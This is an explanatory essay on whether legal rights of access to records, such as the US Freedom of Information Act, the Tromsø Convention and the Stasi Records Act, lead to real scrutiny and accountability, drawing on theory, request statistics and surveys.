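# Whether legal rights of access to records produce real public scrutiny

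## What a right of access to records is and what counts as scrutiny

A right of access to records is a legal entitlement to inspect, or receive copies of, records that someone else holds. Most such rights apply to records held by the state, under statutes known as freedom of information or right to information laws. Only 12 countries had such a law in 1990 (Calland and Bentley, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Accountability and Transparency Initiatives*), but more than 90 did by 2014 (Martini, 2014, *Right to information laws*). Supporters expect these laws to expose misconduct and so discourage it. Whether they do depends on many things that happen after a law is passed.

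From 1 July to 12 August 2026, between ten and four on weekdays, any person could inspect the accounting records of Wirral Council, a local authority in north-west England. If nobody came, the right still existed, but no outsider learned anything new about how the council spends its money. Officials can also inspect records that no member of the public may see. *IPCs decision 5 April 2019* (2019) records that in March 2019 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees British surveillance powers, sent inspectors into MI5, the domestic security service, to check how one of its computer systems handled data collected under warrant. Six months of inspections followed. By October, according to *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019), a notice from the commissioner's office, MI5 had put substantial resources into repairs and its use of the system was fit for purpose.

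### How an access law works

The American Freedom of Information Act and the Tromsø Convention show the usual parts of a right of access. The American act is section 552 in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, and is described here as it stood in 2024. The Council of Europe (2009) drew up the convention as a minimum standard for national laws, and it has been in force since December 2020. The Council of Europe's *About the Convention* lists 17 parties, which do not include Britain, France or Germany.

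Almost anyone may request records. The American statute lets "any person" request agency records, although intelligence agencies may not use it to release records to foreign governments or their representatives. Under the convention, applicants need not give reasons, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2009) extends the right to foreigners living abroad, whatever their motives.

The range of bodies is narrower. The American statute covers the executive branch, including government-controlled corporations and independent regulators, but not Congress or the courts. The convention covers administration at every level. It covers legislatures and courts only in their administrative work, and private bodies only where they exercise administrative authority, though states can choose to cover more. Neither text gives anyone a right to see an ordinary company's files, but people can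 ask an agency for its copy of what a company has sent it.

An American agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply with a request. In unusual circumstances, such as a search through a mass of separate records, it can normally add up to ten more. This deadline covers only the decision. The agency must then release the records "promptly", with no set number of days. If the agency misses the deadline, the requester may go straight to court, where a judge can give the agency more time in exceptional circumstances. An ordinary backlog does not count as exceptional unless the agency shows reasonable progress in reducing it.

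Fees depend on who is asking. Commercial requesters pay for search, copying and review; journalists and academic researchers pay only for copying; and everyone else pays for search and copying. Non-commercial requesters get the first hundred pages free, and those who pay for searches also get the first two hours free. The agency must reduce or waive the fees if disclosure is likely to contribute significantly to public understanding of government and does not mainly serve a commercial interest.

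Then come the exemptions, the legal grounds on which the record holder (the body that has custody and decides first) may withhold a record. The American statute has nine:

- properly classified defence and foreign policy secrets
- internal personnel rules
- matters that another statute keeps secret
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information
- internal memoranda that would be privileged in litigation
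- personnel, medical and similar files
- law enforcement records whose release would do one of several listed harms
- reports on the examination of banks and other financial institutions
- geological data about wells

Under the American statute, an agency may withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the protected interest, or if other law forbids disclosure. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. The convention adds a balancing test, under which even a harmful disclosure should go ahead if an overriding public interest favours it. The American statute has no such general override.

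A refused requester can turn to an appeal body, meaning a court, commissioner or tribunal with power to overturn the refusal. In the United States, the first appeal goes to the head of the agency that refused the request, so it has little independence. After that, a federal court decides the matter afresh. The agency has the burden of justifying its refusal, and the judge may read the disputed records in private. The convention requires review by a court or another independent body, as well as a quick and inexpensive form of review.

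### Four forms of access

The procedure just described is called public access because anyone may request records without showing a personal interest in them. Martini gives the example of a local organisation in Mexico that used requests to find out who received money from the largest federal farm subsidy. It found that the main beneficiaries were rich and productive farmers, not the poorest and smallest.

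Own-file access is a person's right to see the records kept about them. In Germany, the Stasi Records Act gives people this right to the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash read the file kept on him, and Wisser and Blanco-Rivera (2015), in *Surveillance, documentation and privacy*, quote his summary of what such reading brings: "painful encounters, truth-telling, friendship-demolishing, life-haunting". Such a reader knows things that no journalist does, because he was there, but he may only want to learn which friend informed on him.

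Inspector access lets an authorised examiner, such as an auditor, a commission or a regulator, see records that stay closed to everyone else. In bank supervision, for example, examiners go through a bank's books, but the US Freedom of Information Act exempts their reports from public request.

Publication without request means that the record holder must publish records on its own initiative. American agencies, for example, must post online any record that they have released to one person and that people have requested three or more times. This rule ties publication to existing demand, so it does little to open up records that nobody has thought to request.

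### Use, scrutiny and accountability

Use of an access right means asking for a record, inspecting it or receiving a copy. Scrutiny is the examination of records by someone who is independent of the record holder and able to judge the conduct the records show. Accountability is an obligation to answer for conduct, backed by a body that can impose consequences.

People often use a right of access without scrutinising the institution that holds the records. A firm may request old tender documents, for example, only to price its next bid. Even large releases can fail to produce scrutiny. *The Puzzle of Transparency Reforms in the Council of the EU* (Naurin 2017) distinguishes transparency, the availability of information, from publicity, which requires that people outside the institution take the information in. The Council, where ministers of the member states negotiate EU law, has released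 thousands of documents and broadcasts some of its deliberations, but Naurin argues that people outside a small circle of experts still do not understand why it decides as it does.

Scrutiny can likewise end without accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens does not count freedom of information as accountability in itself, because it gives forums material but does not require any particular forum to examine it. Ombudsmen and audit offices do examine such material and can expose waste, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. Enforcement falls to parliament, which may be occupied with other business.

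Under Bovens's definition, consequences need only be possible, so an official whom a committee questions and then clears has been held to account, though a tally of dismissals would not include him. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as damage to a reputation. These are real, but they are easy to claim and very hard to count, so when judging evidence it is safer to ask whether a court, parliament, regulator or employer was in a position to act.

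English local audit law separates the right to see records from the right to challenge them. According to a notice from Rudston Parish Council, any interested person may inspect and copy a council's bills, contracts and receipts, but only local electors may ask questions about the accounts and object to them.

### Six steps from conduct to consequence

Political scientists usually break accountability into three steps, according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. In Bovens's version, the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgment. A record must reach the forum before any of this can happen, and an access law has most of its effect before that point. This longer process has six steps, each requiring its own kind of evidence.

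1. Someone makes a record of the conduct and keeps it. The right covers existing documents only; under the convention no authority has to create new ones on request. The best evidence here comes from outside the archive: an event known from witnesses or from another body's papers, which the holder's own files turn out to document. Rules on retention and logs of destruction help too. In the United States a lawsuit brought in 1979 halted the destruction of FBI files, and Wisser and Blanco-Rivera report that the ban lasted until a judge approved a retention plan in 1986.

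2. An outsider learns that the record exists and asks for it. Request logs would show this, together with surveys of people who had reason to ask and did not. The step can fail by design. Where the very existence of an FBI file on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence or international terrorism is classified, the Bureau may treat the file as lying outside the access law altogether.

3. The holder releases the record, or an appeal body orders the release. American agencies must publish yearly figures on refusals, appeals and waiting times. Silence is a separate failure, and independent monitors have tried to measure it: Martini cites findings that Spanish institutions ignored 57 percent of requests in 2013 and South African authorities more than 40 percent. Both figures are now over a decade old. Even a high release rate would prove little if the pages that mattered were the ones held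 back.

4. A reader understands it. The sign to look for is a specific claim, drawn from the records, that others can check and that the holder had not volunteered. Calland and Bentley describe public hearings organised by MKSS, a movement of workers and farmers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, at which someone reads official spending records aloud to the assembled villagers. Many villagers discovered that they stood in the books as beneficiaries of anti-poverty schemes that had never paid them. Others heard of large payments to contractors for works that nobody had carried out. No training in accountancy was necessary. They knew whether they had received the money and whether the works were there.

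5. The finding reaches a body with power. A complaint, a court filing, a question in parliament or an inspection order that cites the finding would establish this. Press coverage helps to carry a finding there, but does not show that it arrived.

6. That body acts. The evidence would be a dismissal, a repayment, a quashed decision or a changed rule, along with some reason to think that the record brought it about. After the subsidy disclosures in Mexico the minister of agriculture lost his post and the government later capped eligibility, which looks like a complete chain. The British scandal over the expenses of members of parliament is murkier. Journalists and campaigners had filed requests, but the information leaked before the official response, so the access law can claim only part of the credit.

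If, for illustration, each of the six steps succeeded four times in five once the earlier ones had succeeded, only about a quarter of cases would reach the end (0.8 to the sixth power is roughly 0.26). A handful of success stories therefore cannot settle whether a right of access produces real scrutiny. Martini's examples show that all the steps can succeed, but they come without a count of the requests that led nowhere. Calland and Bentley concede that campaigners have a hundred stories but patchy data.

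The six steps also miss deterrence. Officials who expect their records to be read may behave better, in which case the law works without producing a finding. Calland and Bentley relay a claim that most of the 6,000 million rupees allocated for drought relief in Rajasthan in 2004 went to its intended purpose because the hearings had frightened corrupt officials. They give no figure for an earlier year for comparison. Deterrence is plausible, but showing it requires a comparison with places or periods in which nobody could see the records.

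### Security files, and the records of AI developers

Police and intelligence files test this chain more than council accounts do. Most readers lack the holder's expertise. When MI5 briefed the commissioner's office in February 2019, the account was so complicated that those present could not take a full note, and the office did not receive a clear written description until 11 March. These agencies also have honest reasons for secrecy, since a released file can expose a source or a method. But the agency holding the file may itself be under suspicion, which gives it a strong incentive to use those reasons as cover for dishonest ones. The commentary on the Tromsø Convention warns against using national security to hide human rights abuses, corruption, administrative errors or embarrassment. An outsider still cannot tell from a blacked-out page whether it protects national security or hides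 one of these.

Inspectors have the same problem in a milder form, because they depend on the holder to tell them where to look. MI5 knew of serious compliance risks for at least a year before it informed the commissioner, according to Computer Weekly's *MI5 slammed by watchdog for failing to delete intercepted phone and internet data*. Two campaigning organisations later took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, whose published judgment refers to the systems only by code letters. According to Brick Court Chambers' summary, the tribunal called MI5's silence "a serious misjudgment" and held that bulk surveillance warrants issued in those circumstances were unlawful. MI5's conduct was therefore eventually scrutinised, even though the public could not have requested the underlying file.

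Companies that build advanced AI systems hold records that raise some of the same difficulties. An evaluation record is the set of documents and logs showing how a developer or an outside tester tested an AI model and what the tests found. It includes the tasks, the model's answers and actions, the scoring, and which safeguards were on. An incident record covers an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside its permitted scope. It may contain logs of what the system did, a timeline, and the messages in which staff worked out what had happened and whom to tell. The developer writes both kinds of record, understands them better than almost anyone else, and can cite trade secrets and security as reasons to withhold them. Developers are usually private companies, so a general access law covers these records only when a public body holds a copy. Any further access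 depends on the developer's consent or on separate AI disclosure laws.

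## Theories of when disclosure leads to accountability

The simplest argument for access rights is that officials misbehave partly because nobody can see what they do. Records let outsiders see misconduct, and those who see it will get someone to punish it, so more access should mean less misconduct. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) warn that a closely related intuition can be wrong, namely that anything that makes information easier for voters to get must improve accountability. Theorists disagree about where the argument for access rights fails.

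### What a release reveals, and who can punish

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox questions whether disclosure shows how institutions behave and whether exposure leads to punishment. He calls transparency opaque when an institution releases information that is unreliable or does not reveal how it behaves in practice. Clear transparency gives reliable information about performance, such as who was responsible for a decision and where the money went. A ministry could publish its entire budget and still be opaque in this sense if the budget did not show what each contractor received.

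Fox also divides accountability into a soft and a hard form. Soft accountability, or answerability, requires an institution to explain its conduct. Hard accountability adds the possibility of sanctions. Opaque transparency leads to neither. Clear transparency can lead to answerability, because outsiders can ask specific questions that are hard to evade. It cannot supply sanctions, because publishing a document gives nobody the power to dismiss, fine or prosecute. An institution must already have that power and be willing to use it. Publicity may shame an official into changing course, but an official who feels no shame can wait for the attention to fade. Soft accountability does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that consequences at least be possible.

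Some evidence supports Fox's emphasis on sanctions. *Information and Accountability* (Tsai, Morse and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 43 studies published between 2007 and 2016 on whether information improves the performance of unelected officials. Information seemed to help most where higher levels of government were willing and able to punish poor performance below them. But the studies were few and unevenly spread, with 25 from India, Indonesia and Uganda and 26 on schools or health care.

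### Disclosure that enters people's routines

A reader also needs some use for the information. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) study laws that make companies or agencies publish specific facts in a standard format, such as calories on menus. They argue that such a law must complete an "action cycle" to work. Consumers must see the information, understand it and change their choices because of it. The company must then notice the change, work out why it happened and respond by reducing a risk or improving its service. Many policies fail at one of these steps. Consumers may not care, for instance, or the company may misread why its sales have fallen.

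*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006), an earlier study of eight major policies, reached the stricter conclusion that disclosure works only when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the people who disclose it. Restaurant hygiene grades show why this might be so. Diners have to choose a restaurant anyway, and can read a grade on the door in a second. Owners will notice if a bad grade drives customers away, because they already watch their takings.

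Access laws have few of these advantages. A released file arrives in whatever form an official wrote it, often long after the event, and the person who receives it may have no decision to make. Someone who learns that the local police misused informants, for example, cannot switch to another police force. If the theory is right, access rights depend heavily on people who read files for a living, such as reporters, litigators and opposition researchers. Weil and colleagues agree that such third parties can make complex information usable, but warn that their agendas may differ from those of the people they claim to represent.

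### Regular inspection and complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, offered a more optimistic account of how legislatures use outsiders. Magazinnik, in *The Bureaucracy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lays out their argument in three premises:

1. Congress can oversee agencies in two ways. In "police patrol" oversight it goes looking for trouble itself, by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight it gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch agencies and complain, including access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court.
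2. Members of Congress want to be re-elected, so they seek credit and avoid blame.
3. Agencies act as agents of Congress.

Members of Congress will prefer fire-alarm oversight because other people do the monitoring and members spend their time on problems that their constituents care about. Congress may therefore control its agencies even if it conducts few inspections.

Public access is a form of fire alarm oversight, and inspector access is a form of patrol oversight. Fire alarm oversight depends on the people who raise the alarms, and Cameron and Gordon collect several reasons to doubt them. In a 2003 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, clients complain when an official wrongly refuses them a benefit but keep quiet when he wrongly grants one, so errors of the second kind go unreported. In a later model of dissenting judges, a higher court learns to ignore a judge who dissents too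 readily. Cameron and Gordon argue that voters can learn a great deal from a challenger's accusations in an election, but only if they can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the accusations fake. A right of access to records can help here, since a copy of an invoice is much harder to dismiss than a rival's word.

Fire alarms work worst for harm that the victim cannot see. A villager knows that he never received his wages, but a person whose telephone calls a security service has recorded usually does not know it, and so has no reason to complain or ask for a file. The theory suggests that inspection works better for such hidden conduct. The political scientist Rachel Potter, whose criticism Magazinnik also summarises, adds that agencies write many of their own procedures and can design them to suit themselves. A record holder has similar control, because it decides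 how to file a record and whether to classify it long before any outsider asks for it.

### Why better release may achieve little

If each of the six steps from record to consequence succeeds 80 percent of the time, about 26 percent of cases end in a consequence. If the success rate of one step falls to 10 percent and the other five stay at 80 percent, only about 3 percent do.

Suppose the weak step is understanding the records, because they are technical or because the revealing page looks like all the others. A campaign then gets the holder to release everything anyone requests.

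| Chance of success at each step | Consequences per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| All six steps at 80% | 262 |
| Understanding at 10%, the other five at 80% | 33 |
| Understanding at 10%, release at 100%, the other four at 80% | 41 |
| Understanding at 20%, the other five at 80% | 66 |

Perfect release adds eight consequences per thousand cases, while raising understanding from 10 to 20 percent adds 33. If release were the weak step instead, at 10 percent, repairing it would raise the total from 33 to 262. The value of a stronger access law therefore depends on where cases are currently failing, and there is little evidence about where they fail. Tsai and colleagues found that most of the interventions in their review addressed only one or two steps between information and accountability. For example, many researchers measured whether citizens monitored officials more closely, but few checked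 whether anyone was punished.

The numbers are invented, and the steps affect one another. A holder that must release everything can hand over ten thousand pages, which lowers the chance that a reader will understand them. A determined newspaper can raise the chances of a request, of understanding and of a hearing in parliament. Success may therefore be concentrated in a few cases that complete every step, while most make little or no progress.

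### Deterrence without requests

Defenders of access rights can reply that counting consequences misses deterrence, which can work even when few people request records and no official is dismissed. McCubbins and Schwartz's theory allows for this because, as Cameron and Gordon note, an agency that expects an alarm may avoid the action that would trigger it.

An official who weighs only gains and penalties will refrain from misconduct if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, exceeds the gain. If that chance is 26 percent, a penalty about four times the gain is enough, but if it is 3 percent, the penalty must be more than thirty times the gain. Deterrence depends on the same six steps as punishment, so a failure at any step weakens both.

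Officials may be less calculating than this. In *Disclosure*, a review of research on mandatory disclosure, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) conclude that it often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a significant effect on those who must provide it. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story of a murderer who imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. They give the example of an American rule requiring employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals, which seems to have changed employers' decisions more than workers', and to have had more impact where a union could interpret the complex information. Weil and colleagues cite research which found that some chemical companies began to reduce their toxic pollution once they had to disclose it, before the press and public had responded.

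These cases support deterrence, but they apply less well to requests for records. The chemical companies knew that their figures would be published. An official under an access law has less to fear, because he knows only that somebody might ask for a file and that his own agency will first decide whether to release it. Disclosure also does not always improve behaviour. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel entitled to pursue their own interests because they have given fair warning.

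### Do officials write less down?

An official who fears disclosure can also keep misbehaving but avoid leaving a record, for example by telephoning instead of writing or by holding meetings without minutes. Critics call this the chilling effect, and it would undermine the first of the six steps.

If all six steps begin at 80 percent, 26 percent of cases end in a consequence. If a reform then raises release to 100 percent, but officials respond by recording only 60 percent of the conduct that matters, that share falls to just under 25 percent. Full release produces fewer consequences than 80 percent release did if officials record less than 64 percent of that conduct. Courts, auditors and the officials' own successors also lose the records that officials stop making.

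Researchers at University College London studied the effects of the British Freedom of Information Act by surveying requesters and interviewing 56 officials in eight government departments. According to Calland and Bentley, the researchers concluded that the act had increased transparency and accountability but had not met its supporters' more ambitious aims or confirmed its opponents' worst fears. One prominent fear was a chilling effect. In 2012, the House of Commons Justice Committee heard from former ministers and senior officials who believed that the effect was real, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that the act had caused one.

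This reply is fairly weak, because officials have reason not to admit in an interview that they avoid writing things down, and researchers can't count notes that were never written. But a thin modern file does little by itself to prove the critics' case, since records have also become thinner for reasons unrelated to access laws, such as the move from letters to email and messaging. Defenders can add that officials need records to get invoices paid, defend lawsuits and hand over work to colleagues. Officials are therefore unlikely to stop writing things down altogether, but they may still avoid recording the few matters that an outsider would most like to read about.

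### The burden on regulators

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017) that a law intended to check power can end up hampering the parts of government that check private power. American access law covers agencies but not private companies, so a chemical firm can make its regulator search through years of correspondence, while the regulator's supporters cannot do the same to the firm. Answering these requests takes staff time that the regulator could have spent on enforcement. Security agencies, whose conduct may most need scrutiny, can withhold records as classified. Pozen would rely more on agencies publishing records without being asked and on other forms of oversight.

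Defenders of access requests have a good reply to part of this criticism. Under a publication rule, the legislature or the agency chooses in advance what to publish and is unlikely to choose a memorandum that embarrasses it, whereas a request lets an outsider choose. A losing bidder who exposes a rigged tender also serves the public, even if his motive is commercial. To offset the cost of handling requests, Congress could raise the fees that commercial requesters already pay.

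The reply does not address Pozen's point that the law covers regulators but not the firms they regulate. How much that matters depends on who makes the requests and how often their requests uncover misconduct, which has to be judged from the request statistics.

### Rewarding appearances

People who know that others are watching may improve whatever the watchers can see. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives the example of American mutual funds, which at the time had to disclose their holdings every six months. Managers could rearrange a portfolio just before the reporting date and change it back just afterwards. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to report only some measures of patient safety may let unreported risks grow or discourage the admission of high-risk patients.

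Prat's own model shows that disclosure can do harm even when nobody cheats. An official wants voters to think he is able. Half of all officials are able and half are weak, and neither the voters nor the official knows which kind he is. He has to choose between A and B, each of which is right half the time, and he has some private evidence about which is right. In Prat's numerical example, an able official's evidence always points to A when A is right, but is equally likely to point to A or B when B is right. A weak official's evidence is always equally likely to point to either.

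If voters learn only whether a decision turned out well, an official does best to follow his evidence, because success makes him look able. Suppose able officials make four of eight decisions and weak officials make the other four. In the four cases where A is right, both able officials choose it, and so does one of the two weak ones. In the four cases where B is right, all four officials guess, and two are correct. On average, five of the eight decisions are right.

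If voters see the choice as well as the result, choosing B makes an official look weak, because able officials' evidence points to A more often than weak officials' evidence does. Officials whose evidence points to B therefore choose A. All eight officials choose A and four are right, one fewer than when voters saw only the result. Voters also learn nothing about which officials are able, because they all make the same choice.

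In Prat's model, information about the consequences of a decision helps voters. Only information about the decision itself can hurt them, and only under certain conditions on the officials' evidence. A later model, *Costly transparency* (2012), finds that the harm arises when people already have a strong view about which course is right. In such a case, if they benefit from learning the consequences, they benefit even more when they don't see the decision. Results like these lend support to protecting internal advice, as access laws commonly do, but not to withholding figures on what a policy achieved.

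The model is also about competence, whereas much of what people hope to find in official files is theft, abuse or idleness. For these problems, Prat cites an older result by the economist Bengt Holmström that more information about the agent never hurts the principal if rewards and penalties can depend on what the principal observes. An official who takes bribes is not exercising valuable private judgement that disclosure could suppress. A full file might even remove some of the harm in Prat's example, since it could contain the evidence that the official ignored. However, an official who expects the file to be read may choose carefully which evidence to include.

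### What the evidence can test

These theories make different predictions about what happens when people gain access to records:

- If Fox is right, the same kind of release should lead to more dismissals, repayments and quashed decisions where a court or regulator can impose them. Where no such body exists, it should lead to explanations at most. Lindstedt and Naurin tested a related claim by comparing countries.
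- If disclosure has to enter people's routines, then a small group of professional readers should account for most findings of misconduct, and standardised records should produce more findings than raw files.
- If oversight depends on complaints, requests should uncover harm to people who know that they have been hurt and can organise. Auditors who choose their targets at random should find kinds of misconduct that requesters miss.
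- If access deters, conduct should improve even where requests are rare. Researchers would have to measure it without relying on the holder's own files, for example by checking whether a road exists. The improvement should fade once officials learn that nobody reads the files or acts on them.
- If access chills record-keeping, files should become thinner on sensitive subjects that people can request, compared with equally sensitive subjects that are exempt.
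- If Pozen is right, regulators should spend much of their effort on commercial requests, and security agencies should release little that bears on their own misconduct.
- If Prat's model describes real officials, publishing their individual decisions should make those decisions more alike and no more successful. Publishing only the results should not have this effect.

The prediction about deterrence is the hardest to test, because an access law that deters official misconduct and one that everyone ignores can both result in few requests and no scandals.

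## Who uses access rights: request statistics and surveys

Pozen's complaint that American access law burdens regulators depends on who files the requests, and at many regulators most requesters are businesses. The law professor Margaret Kwoka (2022), in *Testimony on Fees*, gives figures for eight federal agencies, and commercial requesters made up the majority at all of them, with shares from 57 to 96 percent. The share was 69 percent at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the stock market, and 79 percent at the Environmental Protection Agency.

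Companies have used the law heavily almost from the start. In 1978, federal auditors found that businesses and law firms had filed 58 percent of the requests they examined. In *Frequent Filers* (2006), the Coalition of Journalists for Open Government classed about two-thirds of 6,439 requests to 20 departments and agencies as commercial.

Some of these companies request records to sell to others. Kwoka's *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) describes firms whose entire business is reselling federal records at a profit. Such a firm needs to know that someone will pay for a document, but it doesn't need an opinion about how the agency behaves.

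### Immigrants and journalists

People who want their own immigration files are the largest group of requesters in the United States, ahead of companies and journalists. Kwoka estimates that they make about 461,000 of the 860,000 federal requests each year, or 54 percent. Around 384,000 of these go to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border agency, 55,000 to the office that runs the immigration courts, and 20,000 to the State Department. The estimate is rough because she calculated it from rounded percentages. The share of requests for any kind of personal file must be higher, because people also ask for their own tax, social security, prison and veterans' health records.

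The number of FOIA requests has grown. Kwoka put it at over 700,000 a year in a 2018 article whose abstract Mulvey reproduced in *FOIA News*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press* puts it at nearly a million and says that journalists make less than 3 percent of them. Journalists also seldom go to court over a refusal. Kwoka found that news organisations were only 1 to 2 percent of FOIA plaintiffs.

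News media make under 3 percent of requests on average nationally, but their share is much higher at some agencies. In Kwoka's figures, they made 30 percent of requests to the office of the Secretary of Defense, 21 percent to the Secret Service, 13 percent to the Transportation Security Administration and 12 percent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. All four do work related to security or safety, and outsiders have few other ways to see how they do it.

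### Why a high count need not mean scrutiny

Percentages like these can mislead because a group's share also depends on how many requests everyone else files. Suppose that journalists make 3 percent of Kwoka's 860,000 requests, or about 26,000. If the government began giving immigrants their files automatically, the 461,000 immigration requests would disappear and the same 26,000 would become more than 6 percent of the total. The press would seem to be using the law more, though it filed no more requests. Conversely, growth in other people's requests may explain part of an apparent decline since 2006, when a study that Kwoka cites found that journalists made 6 percent of requests.

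The labels are also imperfect. A law firm that wants inspection reports for a lawsuit over a dangerous product may be classed as commercial, although its client has good reason to ask why the regulator did nothing. A freelance reporter may file as a private individual. Each request counts once, whether it is for one person's visa papers or five years of a minister's correspondence.

Even so, the American figures are weak evidence of mass scrutiny. People who ask for their own immigration files usually need them for their own cases. If they find a mistake and a judge corrects it, the government has usefully answered for one decision. But nobody else learns about the mistake unless a lawyer or reporter collects several such cases and finds a pattern. Commercial requests usually serve a private purpose too, like the firm's request for old tender documents.

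Heavy private use can also hinder scrutiny. Wagner and Cuillier (2024), in *Tale of two requesters*, cite research finding that commercial use increases delays for citizens, journalists, researchers and civil society groups. A national backlog figure would not show how serious this is, because each agency has its own queue. A backlog of commercial requests at the Environmental Protection Agency may well delay a reporter's request there, but a backlog of immigration requests at another agency does not.

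Kwoka notes that a surprisingly large number of the records companies request are of routine kinds. She would require agencies to publish these records without waiting for a request, and does not think that restricting commercial requests would solve the problem. Publishing them would take away the resellers' market and free staff for other work. Any improvement in scrutiny would depend on agencies using the time they saved for the harder requests.

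### The German survey of 2026

A survey, unlike a request log, can include people who have never made a request. In 2026, twenty years after Germany's federal access law took effect, the federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information published the first nationwide representative survey on the subject. According to heise online's *Freedom of Information*, 96 percent of the 2,500 respondents expected authorities to be transparent, but only around 10 percent had ever made a request.

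Of those who had made a request, 54 percent received everything they wanted and 28 percent received part of it, while the authorities clearly refused 5 percent. The other 13 percent presumably include people still waiting and people who never got an answer. These percentages are based on only about 250 people, so the figure for full access could easily be six points too high or too low.

Even ten percent may be an overestimate. It would mean roughly seven million German adults, and some respondents were probably thinking of other dealings with a government office, such as asking for records about themselves. The success rate also depends on how sensitive the requested documents were.

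Studies that follow the requests themselves have found much worse results elsewhere. Bailur and Longley (2014), in *The impact of online Freedom of Information tools*, report that authorities did not reply to 65 percent of email requests in an Italian experiment and 62 percent of requests in Uruguay, both in 2013. These figures are old and come from other countries, so they do not contradict the German survey, but they are based on direct counts of unanswered requests rather than people's memories.

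Who uses the law has since become a political question in Germany. In July 2026 the federal government announced that it would restrict the access law. Supporters of restriction had claimed that abuse was widespread and that some requests cost several hundred thousand euros to answer. In *Informationsfreiheit stärken statt beschneiden*, the Green members of parliament Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2026) reply that the government could not substantiate either claim when members asked it to. The Greens are in opposition and want a stronger law, but they cite the government's written answers, which anyone can check. They add that more than 650,000 people had signed a petition against the plan, which was still undecided at the start of September.

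### Counting applications for the Stasi files

Published totals for requests to see the Stasi files range from 16,000 to 7.5 million. They are all correct but count different things. The largest total includes every kind of request since the Stasi Records Act opened the files at the end of 1991. It comes from a 2025 activity report by the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive, which took over the files in 2021.

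| Kind of request, to June 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from citizens | 3,484,756 | 46.2% |
| Vetting and pension checks by public bodies | 3,482,926 | 46.2% |
| Rehabilitation, compensation and prosecution | 529,111 | 7.0% |
| Research and media | 43,384 | 0.6% |
| Total | 7,540,177 | 100% |

The 3.48 million citizen applications came from a smaller number of people, because some applied more than once. Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022) report in *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* that citizens had filed about 3.35 million applications by the end of 2020. Nearly 2.17 million of these were first applications, and the rest were repeat applications and follow-up requests. The archive's figures for July 2023 to June 2025 show 39,825 first applications, 13,821 repeat applications and 5,499 follow-ups from citizens. Many people apply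 again because an early search found nothing. In most follow-ups, people ask for the real name behind an informant's code name, which the archive can now supply in over 64 percent of cases.

In the same two years, a quarter of first applications came from close relatives of people who had died or gone missing, rather than from people who wanted to read their own files.

The smallest figure comes from the news agency dpa, which reported in *Thousands of Germans access Stasi files, 35 years after reunification* (2025) that the archive had received 16,213 applications from citizens in the first half of 2025. The number matches the archive's table, which combines first, repeat and follow-up applications. If the proportions of the two-year period held, about 11,000 of them were first applications. Citizen applications of all kinds fell from 56,526 in 2019 to 28,571 in 2024.

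The Stasi archive cannot find any documents for about two-fifths of applicants. This does not prove that the Stasi ignored them, because its officers destroyed files in 1989 and 1990, and the archive still holds about 15,400 containers of torn paper. If the archive found nothing for two-fifths of all 2.17 million first applications, it found documents for about 1.3 million.

The Bundesarchiv says in the 2025 report that applicants with no entry, or only an index card, learn this within three to six months. Those with a file wait up to 15 months for copies or an appointment to read it, down from a maximum of 18. People over 80 and the seriously ill can get priority. About 17,000 citizen applications were unfinished in June 2025. Most successful applicants now receive copies by post, and only about 300 people a year go to a reading room.

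### Vetting requests and researchers

About 1.19 million of the 3.48 million checks by public bodies concerned pensions, not the vetting of officials for links with the Stasi. A pension office might ask how long a former soldier or policeman had served. Another 1.76 million were checks on public employees, nearly all made before 2018, with only about a thousand since then. Security clearances account for about 297,000 requests, and checks on members of parliament, judges, mayors and others for 241,000.

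Unlike a citizen's application, a vetting request comes from an employer, a parliament or another body that may be able to act on the answer, such as a ministry asking about its own employee. A citizen who finds an informant's name in a file has to persuade somebody else to act.

Research and media requests make up only 0.6 percent of the total, but they are the closest to what supporters of public access have in mind. The archive received 2,209 of them in the two years to June 2025, or about 90 a month. Researchers filed about three-quarters and journalists the rest. The number of requests is a poor measure of the reading involved, because a single request can require staff to go through 40,000 pages or more. About 12 percent of the requests concerned the Nazi period rather than the Stasi's conduct, because the Stasi had collected Nazi records to use against West German politicians. The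 archive classed only 8 percent under the Stasi as an institution, though requests about the East German opposition, the courts and the police must often bear on the Stasi's conduct too.

### How many people never applied

Nobody knows how many people the Stasi kept files on, so the archive cannot calculate what share of them have applied. Hertwig and Ellerbrock, a psychologist and a historian, ran a representative survey with a colleague, which they cite from an unpublished manuscript. The respondents were 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. 973 thought there might be a file on them, 356 thought there was not, and 988 did not know. Only 277 of the 973, or 28 percent, had applied to see it.

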